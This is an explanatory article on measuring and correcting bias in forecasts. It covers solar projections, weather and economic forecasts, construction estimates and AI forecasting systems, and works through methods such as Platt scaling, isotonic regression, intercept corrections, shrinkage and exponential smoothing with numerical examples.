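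The IEA's explicit forecasts have become more accurate, at least over short periods. TaiyangNews reports that late in 2025 the agency expected almost 600 GW for the year, close to the 605 GW it later counted. *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency forecast 3,600 GW of new solar between 2026 and 2031. If that period covers six full years, the forecast averages 600 GW a year, which would again mean almost no growth in annual additions from 2025.

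This time a flat forecast may be reasonable. Growth in annual additions slowed to 12% in 2025, and SolarPower Europe expected additions to fall in 2026. RTÉ's *IEA trims renewables outlook* reports that in October 2025 the IEA cut its forecast for growth in all renewable power by 2030 from 5,500 GW to 4,600 GW, mainly because of changes in US policy. The old errors are good evidence that the IEA's method was biased during the boom, but weaker evidence about the next few years.

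### Why weather forecasters have an easier task

Dawid cited research that found experienced weather forecasters to be fairly well calibrated, and their working conditions probably help. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow finds out the result within a day or so, and can't easily argue that it almost rained or that the rain is still coming.

Frequent results also make a bias easier to detect. With the builder's bias of three and standard deviation of five, the average error would typically reach two standard errors after about 11 independent forecasts. Someone making daily forecasts could have that many in under two weeks, or a little longer if errors on neighbouring days are correlated. The builder would need 11 years, and an agency that made one five-year forecast after another would need 55 years.

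Quick and clear feedback is not enough to make forecasters well calibrated. The forecaster whose record Brier published learned the results quickly but was still badly overconfident when rain seemed likely. Students know exactly when they finish an assignment, yet they keep expecting to finish the next one sooner than they do. Feedback helps when someone records the forecasts, compares them with the results and uses the comparison to make the next forecast. Weather forecasters also have good physical models and long records of similar days, so feedback can't be the only reason they are well calibrated.

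### Incentives to revise slowly

Some forecasters know about a bias and have reasons to keep it. Buehler and colleagues note that supporters of a large construction project may deliberately underestimate its cost and duration to win political approval. Similarly, the builder may lose a contract by adding three weeks to a quote when a competitor doesn't.

Governments can also influence which assumptions get attention. The IEA brought back its Current Policies Scenario in 2025 after pressure from the Trump administration, according to Carbon Brief's *IEA*. This doesn't mean that the agency changed any figures to please the administration.

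Forecasters who are free to say what they think may still revise too slowly because they don't want to look erratic, like the one who moved only from 30% to 40% when the evidence supported 50%. In that example, the loss of accuracy is small, since the expected Brier score rises only from 0.25 to 0.26. A forecaster could easily accept that loss to look steady, especially if few people will ever calculate the score. Staying at 30% would raise the expected score further, to 0.29.

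Correcting a bias makes errors in the opposite direction more common. Before the correction, about 27% of the builder's projects would finish sooner than forecast, if the errors are normally distributed. Afterwards, half would. Clients used to delays might now complain that the builder was too cautious, even though the forecasts had improved. If an employer punishes these errors more than the old ones, a forecaster is safer keeping the bias.

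## Methods for correcting a biased forecast

A forecaster can correct a bias by applying a rule to each new forecast. The simplest rule adds the same amount every time. More flexible rules can correct a bias that varies with the forecast or the season, but they need longer records.

### Adding the average past error

Corrected forecast = original forecast + average past error

For the temperature forecasts that were two degrees too low, the correction is to add two degrees to each new forecast. The method needs only a record of past forecasts and outcomes. It assumes that the bias is about the same for every forecast and will continue. In Eva and Winkler's study, this assumption held well enough for US interest rates but not for most other US economic forecasts.

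The correction also has to match how the error varies. If a builder's projects take 20% longer than forecast whatever their size, the builder should multiply each forecast by 1.2. Adding three weeks to each would be too much for small projects and too little for large ones. If temperature forecasts are too low in winter and too high in summer, the forecaster should average the errors for each season separately, although this leaves fewer errors in each average.

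### Regressing outcomes on forecasts

The economist Henri Theil proposed a linear correction, which can also fix a bias that changes with the size of the forecast:

Corrected forecast = a + b × original forecast

A linear correction replaces each forecast f with a + bf. The forecaster chooses a and b by fitting a straight line to past forecasts and outcomes. Adding the average past error to each forecast is the special case where b is 1.

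For the economist whose growth forecasts were too extreme, the line is 1 + 0.5 × forecast, which turns a forecast of 4% into 3% and a forecast of 0% into 1%. If these two forecasts are equally common, the average error is zero, so adding it to each forecast would change nothing.

A formula in *Least Squares Prediction*, a set of notes from Portland State University, shows how much a linear correction can help:

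Mean squared error = (average error)² + (s_f − r × s_y)² + (1 − r²) × s_y²

Here s_f and s_y are the standard deviations of the forecasts and outcomes, and r is the correlation between them. Adding the average error to each forecast removes only the first term, while a linear correction removes the first two. If growth has a standard deviation of one point around its average after each forecast, the three terms for the economist's forecasts are 0, 1 and 1, so the linear correction reduces the mean squared error from 2 to 1.

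The gain will be smaller on new forecasts, because the forecaster has to estimate a and b, and in a short record one unusual year can tilt the line. The method also assumes that the old relationship still holds. *Adjusting judgemental extrapolations using Theil's method and discounted weighted regression* (1997) warns that when conditions change, Theil's method can make forecasts worse by correcting for biases that no longer apply. The paper suggests giving more weight to recent observations.

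Meteorologists have tried many versions of this regression. Vannitsem (2011) compared several and judged them partly on whether the corrected forecasts varied by the right amount. In the growth example, b is 0.5, so the correction halves the range of the forecasts. That is right for a single best guess, but applying the same correction to every run of a weather model would also halve the spread between the runs and could make the forecast overconfident.

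### Intercept correction

Economists often correct a model's forecasts using its most recent error, or an average of the last few, instead of a long record of errors. They call this an intercept correction because it has the same effect as changing the intercept, the constant in the model's equation. In *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, Clements and Hendry (1996) show that adding the latest error at every step gives unbiased forecasts if the intercept has shifted once, before the forecast, and nothing else has changed.

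Suppose a model forecasts inflation as 1 + 0.5 × last year's inflation, which implies that inflation will settle at 2%. The true constant then rises permanently from 1 to 2, so inflation will instead settle at 4%. In the year of the change, the model forecasts 2% and inflation is 3%, so the error is +1 percentage point.

| Years ahead | No correction | Add 1 in the first year only | Add 1 every year | Expected inflation |
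|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.8% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 2.4% | 3.9% | 3.9% |

If the economist corrects only the first year, the model pulls the later forecasts back towards the old 2% level.

The example leaves out the noise that the latest error usually contains along with the shift. Clements and Hendry point out that an intercept correction makes forecasts more variable. For a simple one-step forecast, let m be the shift and v the variance of the noise. Without a correction, the expected squared error is m² + v. Adding the latest error to the forecast removes m but brings in that error's noise, so the expected squared error becomes 2v. The correction therefore helps only if m² is greater than v.

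Adding the last project's error to the next forecast would make the earlier builder's forecasts worse, because the bias of three weeks is smaller than the standard deviation of five. The expected squared error would rise from 34 to 50. Adding the average of the last three errors would lower it only slightly, from 34 to 33.3. Intercept corrections work best after a large shift in a quantity that is otherwise easy to forecast.

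An economist can also add only part of the latest error to the next forecast. If each error tends to be half the size of the one before, with the same sign, it makes sense to add half of the latest error. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) uses this kind of dependence between errors to correct averages of several forecasts, and finds that the correction makes some badly performing averages competitive.

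### Correcting probabilities

Adding a constant doesn't work well for probabilities, because adding 15 percentage points to 90% gives 105%. Forecasters can avoid this by working with the logit, which is the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The correction is a straight line, as in Theil's method:

logit(p′) = a + b × logit(p)

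Here p is the stated probability and p′ is the corrected one. A positive a raises all probabilities, and a negative a lowers them. If b is greater than 1, it moves probabilities away from 50%, which corrects underconfidence. If b is between 0 and 1, it moves them towards 50%, which corrects overconfidence.

Suppose events given a 20% chance happened 35% of the time. If we assume that b is 1, then:

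a = logit(0.35) − logit(0.20) = −0.62 + 1.39 = 0.77

This multiplies the odds of every event by about 2.15, which turns 50% into 68% and 5% into 10%.

But overconfidence could explain the same record. If we instead assume a is 0, b has to be 0.45 to turn 20% into 35%. The two corrections give different results for every forecast except 20%.

| Stated probability | Correcting direction (a = 0.77, b = 1) | Correcting overconfidence (a = 0, b = 0.45) |
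|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 21% |
| 20% | 35% | 35% |
| 50% | 68% | 50% |
| 80% | 90% | 65% |

When events given low probabilities happen more often than forecast, the forecaster needs results at higher probabilities to tell whether the forecasts were too low throughout or overconfident, meaning too close to 0% and 100%. If events given 80% happened 90% of the time, the forecasts were too low throughout, but if they happened 65% of the time, the forecaster was overconfident.

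In practice, analysts use logistic regression to estimate *a* and *b* together, finding the values that make the actual outcomes most likely. This method, often called Platt scaling, assumes that the same two values suit every question. The value of *a* can correct a directional bias only if "Yes" favours the same side on every question.

Different kinds of question may need different corrections. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes an AI system that tended to be overconfident on questions from the betting site Polymarket but underconfident on questions from the economic database DBnomics. The researchers tried using a separate a for each source but the same b for all of them. A separate a can correct probabilities that are all too low or all too high for a source, but correcting overconfidence on one source and underconfidence on another would require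 a separate b as well.

A new forecaster may not have enough results to estimate either number. *Are Calibrated Decision Models Calibrated on Markets?* (2026) uses a simpler shift for a model that makes weekly stock market forecasts:

logit(p′) = logit(p) − average logit of the forecasts so far + logit(historical frequency)

This shift moves the average forecast to the long-run frequency of the event. The researchers could use it after four forecasts, whereas they waited for 26 known outcomes before using Platt scaling on the same model. It assumes that the recent weeks are typical. If the model's forecasts reflect good evidence that the market will be unusually strong for several months, the shift will remove some of that information.

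### Isotonic regression

Platt scaling can only bend the reliability diagram in a few ways. Isotonic regression allows any shape that doesn't slope downwards. It chooses a corrected probability g(p) for each stated probability p to minimise:

Σ (outcome − g(p))²

The only condition is that g(p) never falls as p rises.

Suppose a forecaster states 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% ten times each, and the events happen 10%, 40%, 20% and 60% of the time. The frequency drops from the second group to the third, so the method merges those two groups and assigns both their average, 30%. The corrected probabilities are 10%, 30%, 30% and 60%.

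Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher stated probability means a more likely event. But it needs more data, because each part of the curve depends on nearby forecasts. If none of the five events with the lowest probabilities happened, it would correct all five probabilities to 0%. *Are Calibrated Decision Models Calibrated on Markets?* limits the corrected values to between 1% and 99% for one of its models.

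The choice of method may hardly matter when the record is large. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), isotonic regression and Platt scaling had Brier scores of 0.0756 and 0.0757 on 4,974 questions.

### Updating the correction with each outcome

Forecasters can keep a correction current by revising it whenever they learn a result. For a constant correction, a simple rule is:

New correction = old correction + k × (latest error − old correction)

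The latest error is the error of the uncorrected forecast. If the old correction is +2, the latest error is +5 and k is 0.1, the new correction is 2 + 0.1 × (5 − 2) = +2.3. Setting k to 1 gives an intercept correction based on the latest error alone. Setting it to 1/n after the nth forecast gives the average of all past errors. A constant k between 0 and 1 gives errors less weight as they age, which helps if the bias drifts slowly.

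For probabilities, analysts can re-estimate a and b after each outcome, using either the whole record or only recent forecasts. They should use only results known when each forecast was made and leave out questions that resolved before their deadlines, because early resolutions are disproportionately "Yes" and would push the probabilities too high.

Analysts can also overstate the benefit of a correction by testing it on questions that helped to set it. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* left out one forecast at a time when testing its correction, but kept other forecasts of the same question in the data used to set it. The researchers acknowledge that this may make the results look too good.

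### Reference class forecasting

Sometimes forecasters have no useful record of their own, but they can find out how similar cases turned out. Kahneman and Tversky proposed a way to use this information in *Intuitive Prediction* (1979). The forecaster chooses a class of similar cases, finds the distribution of their outcomes and makes an intuitive estimate for the new case. The forecaster then judges how well such estimates predict outcomes, and moves the estimate towards the class average:

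Corrected estimate = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between estimates and outcomes, and the formula assumes that both vary by about the same amount. A builder's estimate of four weeks for a kitchen renovation would be corrected to six weeks if similar renovations took eight weeks on average and r is 0.5.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, adapted the idea for public spending. His 2004 guidance for the UK Department for Transport, written with the consultancy COWI, used the cost overruns of past projects to set "uplifts":

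Budget = estimated cost × (1 + uplift)

For rail projects, the uplift was 40% if planners accepted a 50% chance of exceeding the budget, and 57% if they accepted a 20% chance. A £100 million estimate would become £140 million or £157 million. The higher figure includes a safety margin, like the hospital's 108 beds, so it isn't an estimate of the expected cost.

The method needs a set of finished projects with estimates made at a similar stage of planning. It assumes that the new project resembles them, and people can disagree about which projects belong in that set. Planners could compare a new tram line with other tram lines, all railways or earlier projects in the same city, and each comparison may give a different uplift.

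There is some evidence that reference class forecasting makes forecasts more accurate. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) compared it with common project management methods on data from real projects and found that it performed best for both cost and duration. But a test on finished projects can't show how planners will behave once they know that officials will add an uplift.

One objection is that uplifts encourage padding. If managers know that £140 million is available for a project that could cost £120 million, they may find ways to spend the rest. The forecast would then look accurate because the project had become more expensive. Planners could also cancel out a 40% uplift by first cutting their estimate by 29%.

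A smaller average overrun is not enough to show that uplifts work. We would also need to know whether projects with uplifts cost more than similar projects without them. Governments can reduce the temptation to spend the uplift by keeping it in a central reserve and releasing it only when managers show that they need it.

### Correcting weather forecasts several weeks ahead

Weather services have much better data for correcting their forecasts because they can run today's model from past dates and compare these "hindcasts" with what happened. This gives them decades of errors from the current model instead of a record that mixes old and new versions.

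Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning*, use hindcasts and past forecasts to correct predictions for the third and fourth weeks ahead. They divide the historical weather for each place and time of year into five equally common ranges, then count how many of a model's runs fall below each boundary. They correct the resulting probabilities in two ways:

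- Debias++ adds the average past error for that place and time of year, using up to 20 years of data. If a model gave a 30% chance of temperatures below a boundary but they occurred 20% of the time, it subtracts ten percentage points.
- Persistence++ regresses past outcomes on the forecasts, recent weather and the historical average for the date.

The final forecast is the average of the two. Guan and colleagues update the corrections every day, using only data that would have been available at the time.

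A skill score of 0 means a forecast is no better than always giving the historical frequencies, and 1 means it is perfect. From 2016 to 2024, the leading physics-based model, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, scored between 0.07 and 0.10 for temperature after the centre's standard correction. The new method raised these scores by 26% to 37%. It also doubled the average skill of the centre's AI model in 2025, starting from 0.03.

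A live competition in autumn 2025 provides stronger evidence, because the teams had to submit their forecasts before anyone knew the weather. A system that combined two corrected models came first for temperature, rain and air pressure in both weeks, ahead of 34 other teams. The gains are large relative to the models' original skill, but forecasts this far ahead are only modestly better than the historical frequencies.

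Guan and colleagues also tested forecasts of extreme rain for the third week ahead, around 2,435 floods, and for the fourth week, around a similar number. Their method raised skill by 76% to 92%, while the standard correction reduced it to almost zero. This result is harder to interpret because the test covered only places and dates where floods had occurred. A system that gave higher chances of extreme rain everywhere could score better on this test even if it raised too many false alarms. Their method also beat the standard correction in tests of extreme weather across all dates, which avoid this problem.

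### Correcting an AI system's caution

In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), Alur, Stadie and colleagues describe an AI system whose probabilities were too close to 50%. They suspect that training the language model on human feedback caused this. The system makes several independent forecasts of each question, and a supervising model searches for more information to settle disagreements. The system then applies Platt scaling with a = 0 and b = √3, which turns 60% into 67% and 80% into 92%.

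Alur and colleagues took the value of b from earlier theoretical work to avoid fitting it to their test questions. They also tested other corrections on the same 498 questions:

| Correction | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1140 |
| Platt scaling, b = √3 | 0.1076 |
| Platt scaling, fitted to other questions in the same set | 0.1071 |
| Platt scaling, fitted to a different set | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted to other questions in the same set | 0.1097 |
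| Isotonic regression, fitted to a different set | 0.1134 |

The fixed correction improved the score by about 6%. Some of that may be due to the supervising model, which scored 0.1125 without a statistical correction. The improvement over that score is about 4%. Both methods did worse when the researchers fitted them to a different set of questions, and isotonic regression then barely helped.

The same correction made a newer system's forecasts slightly worse. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, applied b = √3 to forecasts from GPT-5.1 with access to news searches, and the Brier score rose from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The model and the questions were both different, so we can't tell which caused the different result. But the correction can do harm when forecasts are already calibrated. If events given 80% already happen 80% of the time, changing the forecast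 to 92% adds about 0.014 to the expected Brier score.

*Beyond Ranking* (2026) found a similar problem when AI models estimated whether documents were relevant to a search. Platt scaling fitted to one collection of documents improved the Brier score on some other collections and worsened it on others. Before relying on a correction fitted to other data, forecasters should therefore test it on their own questions.

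### Correcting forecasts of extreme outcomes

Grouping past forecasts by outcome does even more harm when we fit a correction than when we test for bias. If we corrected the earlier die forecast using only the rolls that came up six, it would become 6 for every roll, and the mean squared error over all rolls would rise from 2.9 to 9.2.

A forecast can be well calibrated overall but describe extreme outcomes badly, and those are often the outcomes people care about most. Wessel and Allen (2026) solve this in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* by restricting the forecast to the same range as the outcomes. For example, if a forecast gives each face of a die a one-in-six chance, restricting it to rolls of 5 or 6 makes those two equally likely. The restricted forecast averages 5.5, which matches the average of those rolls,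 so there is no false bias to correct.

For a range from a to b, let F(x) be the forecast probability that the outcome is below x. The restricted forecast is:

(F(x) − F(a)) / (F(b) − F(a))

Wessel and Allen restrict each forecast to a range of outcomes and find the percentile of each outcome that falls in that range. If the restricted forecasts are accurate, the percentiles should be evenly spread. If they aren't, isotonic regression corrects the forecasts. Wessel and Allen also check whether outcomes fall in each range as often as predicted, because a forecaster could describe extreme events accurately but expect too many of them. They then rescale the restricted forecasts and join them into one complete forecast.

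One test of the new correction used hourly electricity prices in Germany from 2019 and 2020. Prices there sometimes fall below zero when supply exceeds demand. The original forecasts were well calibrated overall but predicted negative prices that were too extreme. Within the negative range, the calibration error was 0.061 originally, 0.064 after a standard correction and 0.005 after the new one. The new correction also made the forecasts slightly less accurate overall, raising the error score from 2.65 to 2.70 euros per megawatt-hour.

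### Adjusting the output or repairing the model

All these methods adjust a forecast after someone has made it. Forecasters can also look for the cause of the bias and remove it.

Suppose half of the builder's projects need a permit that takes six weeks, and the builder always forgets to allow for it. Adding three weeks to every forecast removes the average error, but projects with permits still run three weeks late on average and the others finish three weeks early. Adding six weeks only to projects that need permits gives an expected squared error of 16, compared with 25 for the constant correction.

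The difference matters more when conditions change. If the city abolishes the permits, the builder who adds three weeks to everything will forecast three weeks too long, while the builder who allows for permits separately can remove that step. Pollsters attempt the second kind of correction when they change how they weight their respondents instead of adding points to a candidate's vote share.

Fixing how a forecaster makes predictions can add information that adjusting the finished forecasts can't. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) applied Platt scaling to seven AI models, including three that had been trained for the task. The scaling lowered the four untrained models' Brier scores by 0.077 to 0.102 but hardly changed how well they separated "Yes" cases from "No" cases. After correction, the best of the trained models still scored 0.171, against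 0.200 for Claude Opus 5.

Yuan and colleagues improved their AI forecasts by training a second model to compare the answers to related questions and the reasons for each answer. This lowered the Brier score by 9.3%. When they removed the reasons and left only the questions and probabilities, the improvement fell to 2.7%. Most of the gain therefore depended on the reasons, which a formula applied to the probabilities alone could not use.

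Output corrections are still useful because people who rely on a forecast often can't change the model behind it. They also take little effort and can work before anyone understands the cause of the error. But whoever maintains the correction has to know when the model changes. If developers fix a model that was two degrees too low and nobody removes the old correction, the corrected forecasts will be two degrees too high. Guan and colleagues recommend retraining their correction when the weather model improves, which is practical because hindcasts can supply a new record of errors. A person who changes their forecasting method has no equivalent way to find out how they would have done with it over the past 20 years.

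In *Forecasting after the start of a break in trend*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry treat a run of growing errors in the same direction as a sign that a trend has changed. They first add intercept corrections to offset the errors, then replace the corrections with a new trend in the model. Their simulations suggest that this method can work after only two or three periods, and they illustrate it with UK money demand after a 1984 change in the law.

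With only a few past errors to go on, a forecaster may mistake luck for a new trend. But if the trend has changed, a constant correction will soon be too small. For example, adding the average past error to the IEA's solar projections would still have left them too low while the gap between projections and outcomes was growing.

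## How large a correction should be

The average of a few past errors reflects luck as well as bias. Correcting the next forecast by the full average removes the bias but also carries over the luck, so a smaller correction is often more accurate.

### When full correction beats none

Suppose a forecaster's true bias is b, and the errors are independent with a standard deviation of s. Without a correction, the expected squared error is s² + b². The average of n past errors equals b plus some luck, which has a variance of s²/n. Adding this average to the next forecast gives an expected squared error of:

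s² + s²/n

Full correction therefore helps only if b² is greater than s²/n, which means that n must be greater than s²/b².

The builder from the earlier examples has a bias of three weeks and a standard deviation of five. The break-even point is 25/9, or about 2.8, so the builder needs at least three finished projects. With four, full correction lowers the expected squared error from 34 to 31.25.

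Bias makes up 10% to 20% of a weather model's total error under most conditions, according to *Bias Correction in Ensembles*, a UCAR training lesson for meteorologists. If those percentages refer to squared error, the break-even point is between four and nine independent errors.

### Applying part of the correction

The forecaster can also multiply the average error by a factor c between 0 and 1 before adding it. Statisticians call this shrinkage. It leaves a bias of (1 − c)b and brings in luck with a variance of c²s²/n:

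Expected squared error = s² + (1 − c)²b² + c²s²/n

To find the best factor, we differentiate with respect to c and set the result to zero:

−2(1 − c)b² + 2cs²/n = 0

c = b² / (b² + s²/n)

With four projects, the builder's best factor is 9/(9 + 6.25) = 0.59, which lowers the expected squared error to about 28.7.

| Past projects | No correction | Full correction | Best factor | Best partial correction |
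|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 50 | 0.26 | 31.6 |
| 2 | 34 | 37.5 | 0.42 | 30.2 |
| 4 | 34 | 31.25 | 0.59 | 28.7 |
| 10 | 34 | 27.5 | 0.78 | 27.0 |
| 50 | 34 | 25.5 | 0.95 | 25.5 |

Any positive factor less than twice the best one is better than no correction, so the factor doesn't have to be exact. After two projects, for example, adding half the average error would improve the builder's forecasts, but adding all of it would make them worse.

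Jewson and Hawkins (2009), in *Improving the expected accuracy of forecasts of future climate*, derived the same formula for a similar problem, deciding how much of a climate model's predicted change to add to today's climate when the prediction is uncertain. In their version, b is the true change and s²/n is the variance of the estimate. They found that the best factor stays the same when the aim is an accurate probability forecast instead of a single number.

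### When the true bias is unknown

The formula requires b, which the forecaster doesn't know. If the forecaster uses the average past error instead, chance makes the square of that average larger than b² by s²/n on average, so even a forecaster with no bias would make a correction.

In *Improving Uncertain Climate Forecasts Using a New Minimum Mean Square Error Estimator*, Jewson and Hawkins (2009) tested this solution on simulated samples of ten. It beat both full correction and no correction when the true change was about as large as the standard error of its estimate. It did worse than no correction when the change was very small, and worse than full correction when the change was large.

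They then tried two methods that average over many plausible values of the change and its variance. One of them worked best when the true change was between about 0.7 and 2 standard errors. Ignoring the estimate was best for smaller changes, and using it in full was best for larger ones. Forecasters don't know the true change, so they can't simply use these ranges to choose a method.

Another approach is to say how large the bias is likely to be before looking at the record. This is a prior. Suppose the forecaster thinks that biases of this kind follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of τ. If the errors are also normally distributed, the best correction is:

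Correction = average past error × τ² / (τ² + s²/n)

If the builder's four projects took an average of three weeks longer than forecast, the correction depends on τ as follows:

| Prior standard deviation of the bias (τ) | Factor | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.14 | 0.4 weeks |
| 3 weeks | 0.59 | 1.8 weeks |
| 10 weeks | 0.94 | 2.8 weeks |

We can estimate τ from other forecasters' records. Suppose we have four projects from each of many builders, and the builders' average errors have a variance of 15.25. Luck accounts for 25/4 = 6.25 of this. The remaining 9 reflects real differences between builders, so τ is √9 = 3.

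If the records also show that builders finish two weeks late on average, we should shrink each builder's average towards two weeks late instead of zero. For a builder whose four projects averaged six weeks late, the correction would be 2 + 0.59 × (6 − 2), or about 4.4 weeks.

### Deming's funnel

The statistician W. Edwards Deming used a funnel experiment, which he credited to Lloyd Nelson, to show what happens when people correct for errors that are due only to chance. Georgantzas and Orsini describe the experiment in *Tampering Dynamics*. Someone drops marbles through a funnel aimed at a target, and each marble rolls a little way in a random direction.

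Under the first rule, the funnel stays where it is. Under the second, the person moves it after every drop to compensate for the last error. If a marble lands three inches to the right of the target, they move the funnel three inches to the left.

The second rule doubles the variance. Suppose the funnel starts directly above the target and the first marble rolls e₁. The person moves the funnel to −e₁, and the next marble rolls e₂, so it lands at e₂ − e₁. The two rolls are independent and each has variance s², so the landing point has variance 2s². The same holds for every later drop, because each move cancels the previous adjustment and replaces it with the opposite of the latest roll.

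Reshef's *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement* gives an example with 15 drops. Leaving the funnel alone gives an average squared distance from the target of 7.6. Moving it after every drop, with the same rolls, gives 20.7. The second figure is more than double the first because the run is short.

Under Deming's third rule, the person ignores the funnel's current position and places it as far from the target as the last marble landed, but on the opposite side. The marbles then land on alternating sides of the target, farther away each time. A forecaster makes the same mistake by replacing the old correction with the error of the corrected forecast. If the builder adds three weeks and the next project finishes on time, that error is zero, so the builder would drop the correction and the following project would be three weeks late again. The builder should either add the new error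 to the existing correction or keep a separate record of the original forecasts' errors.

The experiment is consistent with moving a funnel that is off target. *Deming's Funnel Problem* recommends dropping a number of marbles without moving the funnel, then adjusting it once by their average distance from the target. *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment* (Macgregor, 1990) objects that adjustment increases the variance only in certain situations. These situations are uncommon in continuous-process industries, where active control has worked well for decades. When the average of a process drifts, the latest error helps predict the next one.

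### Exponential smoothing

Exponential smoothing is a compromise between ignoring the latest error and reacting to all of it. It uses the updating rule from the previous section with a constant k, so the correction moves a fraction k of the way towards the latest error of the uncorrected forecast. That error gets a weight of k, the one before it k(1 − k), the one before that k(1 − k)², and so on. As Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* explains, the variance of an average with these weights approaches:

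s² × k / (2 − k)

The correction adds the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by s², to the expected squared error. With k = 1, it adds s², as in the funnel experiment. With k = 0.1, it adds only about 5% of s², the same as correcting by an ordinary average of 19 errors.

With a small k, the correction responds slowly when the bias changes. After t updates, a share (1 − k)ᵗ of a sudden change remains uncorrected. If the bias grows by g with every forecast, the correction eventually lags it by g/k. The table shows the long-run results for the builder's standard deviation of five weeks, first with a constant bias and then with one that grows by half a week per project.

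| k | Updates needed to remove half of a sudden change | Expected squared error, constant bias | Expected squared error, growing bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 35 | 25.3 | 650 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 26.3 | 51 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 29.4 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 33.3 | 34 |
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 50 |

Portland State University's *Exponential Smoothing Forecasting* gives 10% to 30% as the typical range for the weight. US weather researchers Cui, Toth and colleagues tried 1%, 2% and 10% in *The Trade-off in Bias Correction between Using the Latest Analysis/Modeling System*, and found that 2% generally worked best. Kim, Moon and colleagues (2007) also settled on 2% for South Korea's weather agency in *Implementation of bias correction scheme on KMA's operational global ensemble prediction system*. At 2%, removing half of a sudden change takes about 35 new errors. Weather forecasters get a new error every day, so this takes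 them about five weeks, but the builder would have to finish 35 projects.

In the US tests, the 2% correction made forecasts of the average more accurate in the first week but less accurate in the second. A correction based on 25 years of errors from an older model did improve that model's second-week forecasts. But the older model's short-range errors were about 50% larger to begin with, which is a drawback of using an older model to get a long record.

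If the bias takes a random step between forecasts, the best weight depends on W, the variance of those steps divided by the variance of the noise:

k = 2 / (1 + √(1 + 4/W))

For example, a weight of 0.1 is best when W is about 0.011, meaning the typical step is about a tenth as large as the typical noise.

People tend not to adjust the weight they give to errors enough to match how stable conditions are. Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011), in *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, asked volunteers to forecast demand from past figures, and found that they overreacted to errors in stable conditions and underreacted in unstable ones. Katok and Hyndman (2023), in *Replication Report for "Demand Forecasting Behavior"*, repeated two of the conditions with 274 students in Texas and Michigan.

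| Condition | Best weight | Original study | Texas | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lasting changes in demand | 0 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Large lasting changes | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The original study found that overreacting in stable conditions hurt forecasts more than underreacting in unstable ones. This is because, in simple smoothing, a weight of 0.39 where 0 is best raises the expected squared error by 24%, while a weight of 0.70 where 0.94 is best raises it by only about 7%.

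### How corrections become too large

Forecasters are especially likely to mistake noise for bias when they search a record for things to correct. Suppose a builder has no bias on any of 20 kinds of project and has finished four of each. The kind with the worst record will typically average almost five weeks late by luck alone. Adding that average to future forecasts for that kind would nearly double their expected squared error. Forecasters can also mistake one striking case for a bias. *Information use in supply chain forecasting* suggests that companies may damage their sales forecasts by paying too much attention to a single past event, such as one promotion.

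Correlated errors make a correction too large by making the record look longer than it is. Suppose the builder's ten past projects all took place in one bad winter, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Their effective number is only 1.8, so the best factor is 0.40 instead of 0.78. For a project in another year, the expected squared error is:

- 34 with no correction
- 38.8 with full correction
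- 33.8 with a factor of 0.78
- 30.4 with a factor of 0.40

Treating the ten projects as independent therefore wastes nearly all of the benefit.

A forecaster can also correct the same bias twice, by repairing the model and continuing to shift its output. If the repair removes more than half of the bias, keeping the full old correction is worse than dropping it. If the forecaster doesn't know whether the repair worked, an intermediate correction is safer. Suppose the builder's new method is equally likely to have removed all of the three-week bias or none of it. Keeping the three-week correction and dropping it each add 4.5 to the expected squared error, while keeping half of it adds 2.25.

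Old corrections can also outlast the conditions that produced them. As UCAR points out, bias correction works poorly when weather patterns are shifting, because a model's bias often depends on the pattern. The forecaster can allow for this by estimating the correlation between the old bias and the new one, written ρ. If biases are equally variable in both periods and centred on zero, the factor becomes:

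ρ × τ² / (τ² + s²/n)

With ρ = 0.5, the builder's factor after four projects falls from 0.59 to 0.30. Even a thousand old projects would raise it only to 0.5, because a longer record improves the estimate of the old bias but not of how much of it remains.

### Widening the interval or shifting it

Sometimes forecasters expect their next errors to share a cause but can't tell which direction the errors will run. A builder moving to a new city might find that inspectors there are faster or slower than usual. If both are equally likely, the builder has no reason to change the central forecast but should widen the interval.

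Suppose the shared error averages zero and has a standard deviation of three weeks, in addition to the usual standard deviation of five weeks. The total standard deviation is √(3² + 5²) = 5.8 weeks, so an 80% interval should extend 7.5 weeks on either side of the forecast instead of 6.4.

As evidence about the direction accumulates, the forecaster should shift the interval further and widen it less. The table uses a prior standard deviation of three weeks and past errors that average +3.

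| Past projects in the new city | Shift | Distance to each end of the 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.5 weeks |
| 4 | +1.8 weeks | 6.9 weeks |
| 100 | +2.9 weeks | 6.4 weeks |

Suppose a deadline is two weeks after the builder's central forecast. With no shared error, the chance of meeting it is 66%. Widening the interval lowers that chance to 63%, whereas shifting the forecast three weeks later instead lowers it to 42%. Widening alone can move the probability towards 50% but not past it.

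Shared error matters even more for a total. The combined delay on ten projects has a standard deviation of about 16 weeks if the errors are independent. Adding the shared error raises this to 34 weeks, because a slow inspection office delays all ten. A simulation of the projects should therefore draw one shared error in each run and apply it to every project.

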